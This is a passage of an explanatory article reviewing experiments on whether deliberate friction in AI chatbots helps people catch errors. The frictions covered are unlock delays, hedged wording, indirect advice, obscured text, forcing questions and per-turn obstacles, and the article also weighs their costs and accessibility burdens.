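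For each person in a time-matched group, the researchers scheduled the writing version to unlock when it had unlocked for someone in the engage-to-unlock group, regardless of what the person had written. Sixty people in the time-matched group received it before they finished. By then, 38 had not yet stated a position with an argument, and 16 had written nothing.

Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same summaries. Four contained a planted flaw, either a misreport of the evidence or a conclusion the evidence did not support.

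| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flaws spotted (approximate) | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Spotted flaws whose type people named correctly | 78.1% | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Flaws both spotted and named correctly | 38.3% | 44.2% | 44.7% |

The figures for flaws spotted can be calculated from the two rows below them. People who had to think before the chatbot would write text for them spotted no more flaws than the others. They were better than the ordinary chatbot group at naming the kind of flaw they had found, but their lead over the time-matched group was just short of statistically significant (p = .051).

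The engage-to-unlock group did judge the passages faster than the ordinary chatbot and time-matched groups. Su and colleagues suggest that early effort gave them an understanding that the ordinary chatbot group had to build up later. But these two groups each spent about 45 minutes on the two tasks combined, so the engage-to-unlock group, having written for longer, may just have been keener to finish. The time-matched group had written for as long and still judged more slowly, which counts against that explanation. However, the researchers recruited that group separately, and a timer fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from getting the writing version.

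The time-matched group also had the guiding chatbot while it waited, so its results do not show the effect of waiting alone. People in both restricted groups copied less AI text into their essays. On average, it made up about a quarter of the final wording, compared with nearly half in the ordinary chatbot group. If the chatbot had made mistakes, fewer might have reached the essays because people copied less, without anyone getting better at spotting them.

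### Less confident and less direct wording

A chatbot can also express doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and other co-authors had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

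This is a better result than waiting produced, but its value in a real chatbot depends on which answers the chatbot expresses doubt about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and expresses doubt about 30. If 14 of the wrong answers are among those 30, a reader who checks only the doubtful answers will check 14 of the 20 mistakes. If the chatbot expresses doubt at random, the same 30 checks will cover about six. The reader may also assume that confident answers are safe, though in the random case one in five of them is still wrong.

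The tenant would have known which line to check on the government's page if the reply had read, "Ninety days usually applies, but I'm not sure about fixed terms of six months or less." A general doubt about the whole reply would not have shown her what to look up. The specific warning is no harder to read than the original, so a warning can be useful without making the text less fluent.

Other researchers have made chatbot-style advice less direct. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether each of 40 claims was true. People gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, using evidence from Wikipedia. In one style, they stated the key evidence directly. In others, they set out the reasoning step by step, asked a question, left out the crucial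 detail, added absurd details or tried to mislead.

Advice raised overall accuracy from 56% to 72%, but the gain depended on the style of advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points and evidence with absurd details by about 18. The absurd details were hard to miss, such as a description of the noble gases as generous and mild-natured. Questions produced no detectable gain, although people spent 18.3 seconds longer on each claim than with the direct evidence.

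The questions may have failed because they gave people no facts to reason from. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, people given direct advice were told that he co-founded Nike, while people given questioning advice were asked only how Nike and ASICS were connected. Someone who didn't know could think about that for a long time without getting any closer to the answer. The extra seconds people spent could therefore reflect confusion as easily as careful thought.

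People also became more confident after every style of advice, including those that did not improve their answers. One participant got used to a style that followed a correct statement with doubtful questions, and "eventually stopped reading the doubtful questions". If readers generally start skipping a chatbot's doubts, the doubts will no longer make them think.

The comparison between styles is rough. Each style had its own five claims, so a style may have done well because its claims were easier, although the researchers chose claims of similar difficulty. They describe the study as an exploratory probe, and name step-by-step reasoning as the most helpful style in one place and direct evidence in another. Each adviser also had its own animal picture, and people learned after each claim whether they had judged it correctly. They could therefore work out which advisers to doubt, which may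 be why even the misleading advice left them slightly more accurate.

### Unfinished output

If people accept polished text because it looks finished, an AI tool could make its text look unfinished. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, tried this with six designers, who spent seven minutes on each of four problems, such as devising an app to help students manage their time. For the first problem, an AI tool presented its ideas normally. For the second, it hid every second word. For the third, it revealed its ideas one word at a time, and for the fourth, it described them only in cryptic metaphors.

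Some of the designers made good use of the difficulty. One picked keywords out of the broken text, and another came up with her own ideas as the words appeared. A third turned the image of a labyrinth into an idea for a maze game. One designer found the difficulty liberating, while another said, "I don't like it at all. It's just annoying."

The number of ideas also varied. The designer who liked picking out keywords had nine with the normal tool and 14 with the metaphors. Another had five normally and one under each kind of difficulty, and a third designer's count fell from five to two with the metaphors. Together, the six had 34 ideas with the normal tool, 23 with hidden words, 33 with the slow display and 32 with metaphors. Hiding words seems to have reduced the number of ideas, while the other two changes made little difference overall.

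Kocaballi and colleagues propose that how readily people treat difficulty as an invitation to think depends on how well they tolerate ambiguity and how they already work with AI. That fits what the six designers said in interviews before the tasks, but six people are too few to test it. All six also worked through the conditions in the same order, so the designers who gave up on the metaphors may have been tired.

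The researchers wanted to stop people settling on the AI's ideas too early, not to help them find errors. They hid words partly because of the 2007 font experiment, whose benefit later studies failed to reproduce. Hidden words leave room for a designer to imagine something better, but a renter can't use her imagination to fill in the length of a notice period. If the tool hid every second word of "The landlord must give you 90 days' notice", she would see "The", "must", "you" and "days'", but not the number she needed to check.

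### Steps people must complete first

In medicine and aviation, checklists and compulsory second opinions interrupt people who might otherwise act on their first impression. Software can do the same by making people reason before they go on, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several versions with 199 people, including one in which people decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. People followed fewer wrong recommendations with cognitive forcing than when they were simply shown the recommendation with an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced this error the most.

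Chatbots now often produce a plan of the steps they propose to take before they write a long document. A plan can look as finished as the document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on such plans in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error in each of three plans and carried it over into the drafts. One plan, for example, left out an essential step.

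Before giving feedback, some people had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions missed the planted errors least often, and those who answered the what-if question missed them most often. This difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. According to the abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the comparison with the control group does not establish that it reduced overreliance at all. The what-if question might instead have made people miss more errors. The assumptions group also rejected sound plans and drafts least often, though the differences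 between groups could be due to chance.

When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45), although the assumptions group had the highest accuracy before the adjustment. In the raw figures, people also did worse on tasks that contained errors, but in the adjusted figures they did better on them. A labelling mistake would explain both reversals if the statistical model was predicting mistakes instead of correct feedback. That is a guess, but until someone resolves the contradiction, it's unclear whether the question helped or harmed.

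The control group also had some reason to look carefully, because everyone rated how ready the output was before and after the forcing step and could earn a bonus for good feedback. A user who can just press "accept" has less reason to look for errors, so forcing steps might make more difference in ordinary software than they did in this study.

In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people use the tool. Both kinds of question sent people back to steps they had skipped and to the source documents, so the questions seem to have prompted some checking. One person, who had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin, then noticed that a step in the plan relied on information missing from the documents. Another said that the what-if question was "more mental work than I expected".

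Other obstacles apply to every message a person exchanges with a chatbot. In Chen and Gero (2026), *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, 24 people wrote short paragraphs with six such obstacles, with an ordinary chatbot and on their own. The obstacles were:

- a minimum of 20 words for each message, with a reply about half as long at most
- a requirement to draft an answer before the chatbot gave one
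- a blurred reply that people could read only while holding down four keys
- a hidden reply that people could reveal for 15 seconds at a time
- replies of one sentence
- replies that consisted only of questions

All six obstacles made the work more demanding and more frustrating than the ordinary chatbot did, and gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. With most of the obstacles, people also remembered more of what they had written. The largest gain came from the chatbot that only asked questions, which raised the average recall score from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who wrote alone scored 0.88.

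Better memory for their own paragraphs suggests that people were more involved in the writing, but it doesn't show that they would notice a false claim. The writing prompts needed no research or factual knowledge, and the researchers did not test whether people caught errors. People who do more of the writing will probably copy fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they may add their own.

### Difficulty that points to an error

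The experiments only partly support the idea that difficulty helps readers only when it points to a possible error. A doubt about one exception shows readers where to look, but a delay doesn't, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Study | What made the task harder | Did it point to a possible error? | Did people catch more wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | A wait of up to 20 seconds | No | No measure |
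| Su and colleagues | Having to make an argument before the chatbot would write | No | No |
| Kim and co-authors (2024) | First-person doubts | Yes, if the doubts fall on shaky answers | Yes |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Questions in place of evidence | Yes, to a gap in what the reader knew | No gain in accuracy |
| Kocaballi and colleagues | Hidden words, slow display, metaphors | No | No measure |
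| Buçinca and co-authors | Mostly having to think or act before seeing the AI's advice | No | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | A question about a plan's assumptions | To a step, but not always the faulty one | No clear gain over the control group |
| Chen and Gero | Six obstacles to each exchange | No, except perhaps the questions | No measure |

Most of the obstacles that don't point people to errors either had no effect on whether people caught them or were not tested. Hard-to-read fonts also failed, which fits this pattern. But deciding before seeing the AI's advice was part of an approach that worked, even though it doesn't show people where the AI went wrong. The question about Nike and ASICS pointed to exactly the right gap but did not help.

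A better explanation may be that people need something to compare the answer with. Someone who has already made a decision can notice that the AI disagrees, so she knows where to look. A question about a gap gives her nothing to compare the answer with unless she knows the missing fact or can look it up. This would also explain why people did well with the paragraphs that best matched an AI's answer, and why writing an argument for a four-day week did not help anyone spot a misreported figure in a summary.

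On this account, asking people to answer first should help those who know something about the subject. The tenant's neighbour, who remembers her own 60-day notice, would type "60 days" and see that the chatbot disagreed. The tenant would type that she didn't know, or perhaps guess three months and feel reassured when the chatbot agreed. Nobody has tested that difference in a chatbot, but researchers could compare people who know a subject with people who don't.

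The tenant would have gained more from being asked, "Is your fixed term longer than six months?" She could have answered in a few seconds, learned that the length of the term matters, and given the chatbot the fact it needed to choose between 60 and 90 days. This question differs from those in Sabouri and colleagues' study because the tenant can answer it and her answer changes the advice. However, this approach only works if the chatbot's model has learned that there is an exception to the 90-day period.

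### What the difficulty costs

With each of the six obstacles in Chen and Gero's experiment, people took longer on average than with the ordinary chatbot or with no AI at all. They averaged 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about 6.1 with the one that only asked questions and about 6.6 with the 20-word minimum. A writer in a hurry might reasonably drop such a tool and write alone or switch to a competitor's smoother one.

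The time also adds up when every answer comes with an obstacle. Suppose the obstacle takes a reader 18 seconds, about as long as the questions took in Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, and one answer in 20 is wrong. She then spends six minutes for every wrong answer. If the extra time lets her catch one in five of the errors she would have missed, she spends half an hour for each error caught. With a chatbot that is wrong only once in 100 answers, she spends two and a half hours. An obstacle on every answer therefore becomes less worthwhile as chatbots improve, unless a single mistake could be very expensive.

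Annoyance depends partly on what people get in return for their effort. Frustration rose more than three times as much with the 20-word minimum as with the requirement to draft an answer first. One person complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". In Su and colleagues' experiment, people in the engage-to-unlock group reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot, but no more frustration or disruption. They had a chatbot to talk to while they waited, and they sent it more than twice as many messages as the other group sent theirs. Fewer than half of those who unlocked the writing version went on to use it.

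People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. Participants in Sabouri and colleagues' study most liked a style that surrounded the key fact with distracting context, but it produced no significant gain in accuracy. They ranked direct evidence in the middle, although it was among the styles that helped them most. A company that adjusted its chatbot to suit user ratings might remove obstacles that help users while keeping others that don't.

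These techniques burden some readers more than others. If a reply disappears after 15 seconds, a person who reads 250 words a minute can read about 60 words of it. Someone who reads 100 words a minute, as some people with dyslexia or limited English do, can read only 25. They have to reveal the reply more than twice as often and may lose their place each time. Fluent readers can often guess a hidden word from the words around it, but people reading in a second language have less context to guess from, and metaphors are especially hard for them.

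Low-vision readers who magnify the screen see only a few words at once, so text that vanishes on a timer is hard to follow. Reading the blurred reply meant holding down keys with both hands, and one participant could not scroll while doing so. Someone who can use only one hand might not be able to read it at all. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, people should be able to turn off, adjust or extend most time limits. The guidelines also set a minimum contrast between text and background, which the pale grey type in the font experiments would probably fail.

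The experiments give little idea of how large these extra burdens are, because most participants could probably read the material comfortably. Tan and colleagues recruited only people who said they were proficient in English, and 97.5% of the participants in Su and colleagues' experiment had an undergraduate degree. Clumsier answers would also be harder to check, probably most of all for readers who already struggle with official prose.

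Designers can reduce these drawbacks by letting people switch the difficulty off, as Kocaballi and colleagues recommend. But the people who most need the difficulty may be the first to switch it off. The designer who called it annoying had copied the AI's ideas word for word when the tool worked normally. Making the difficulty compulsory doesn't guarantee that people will think, either. One of Chen and Gero's participants got past the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request.
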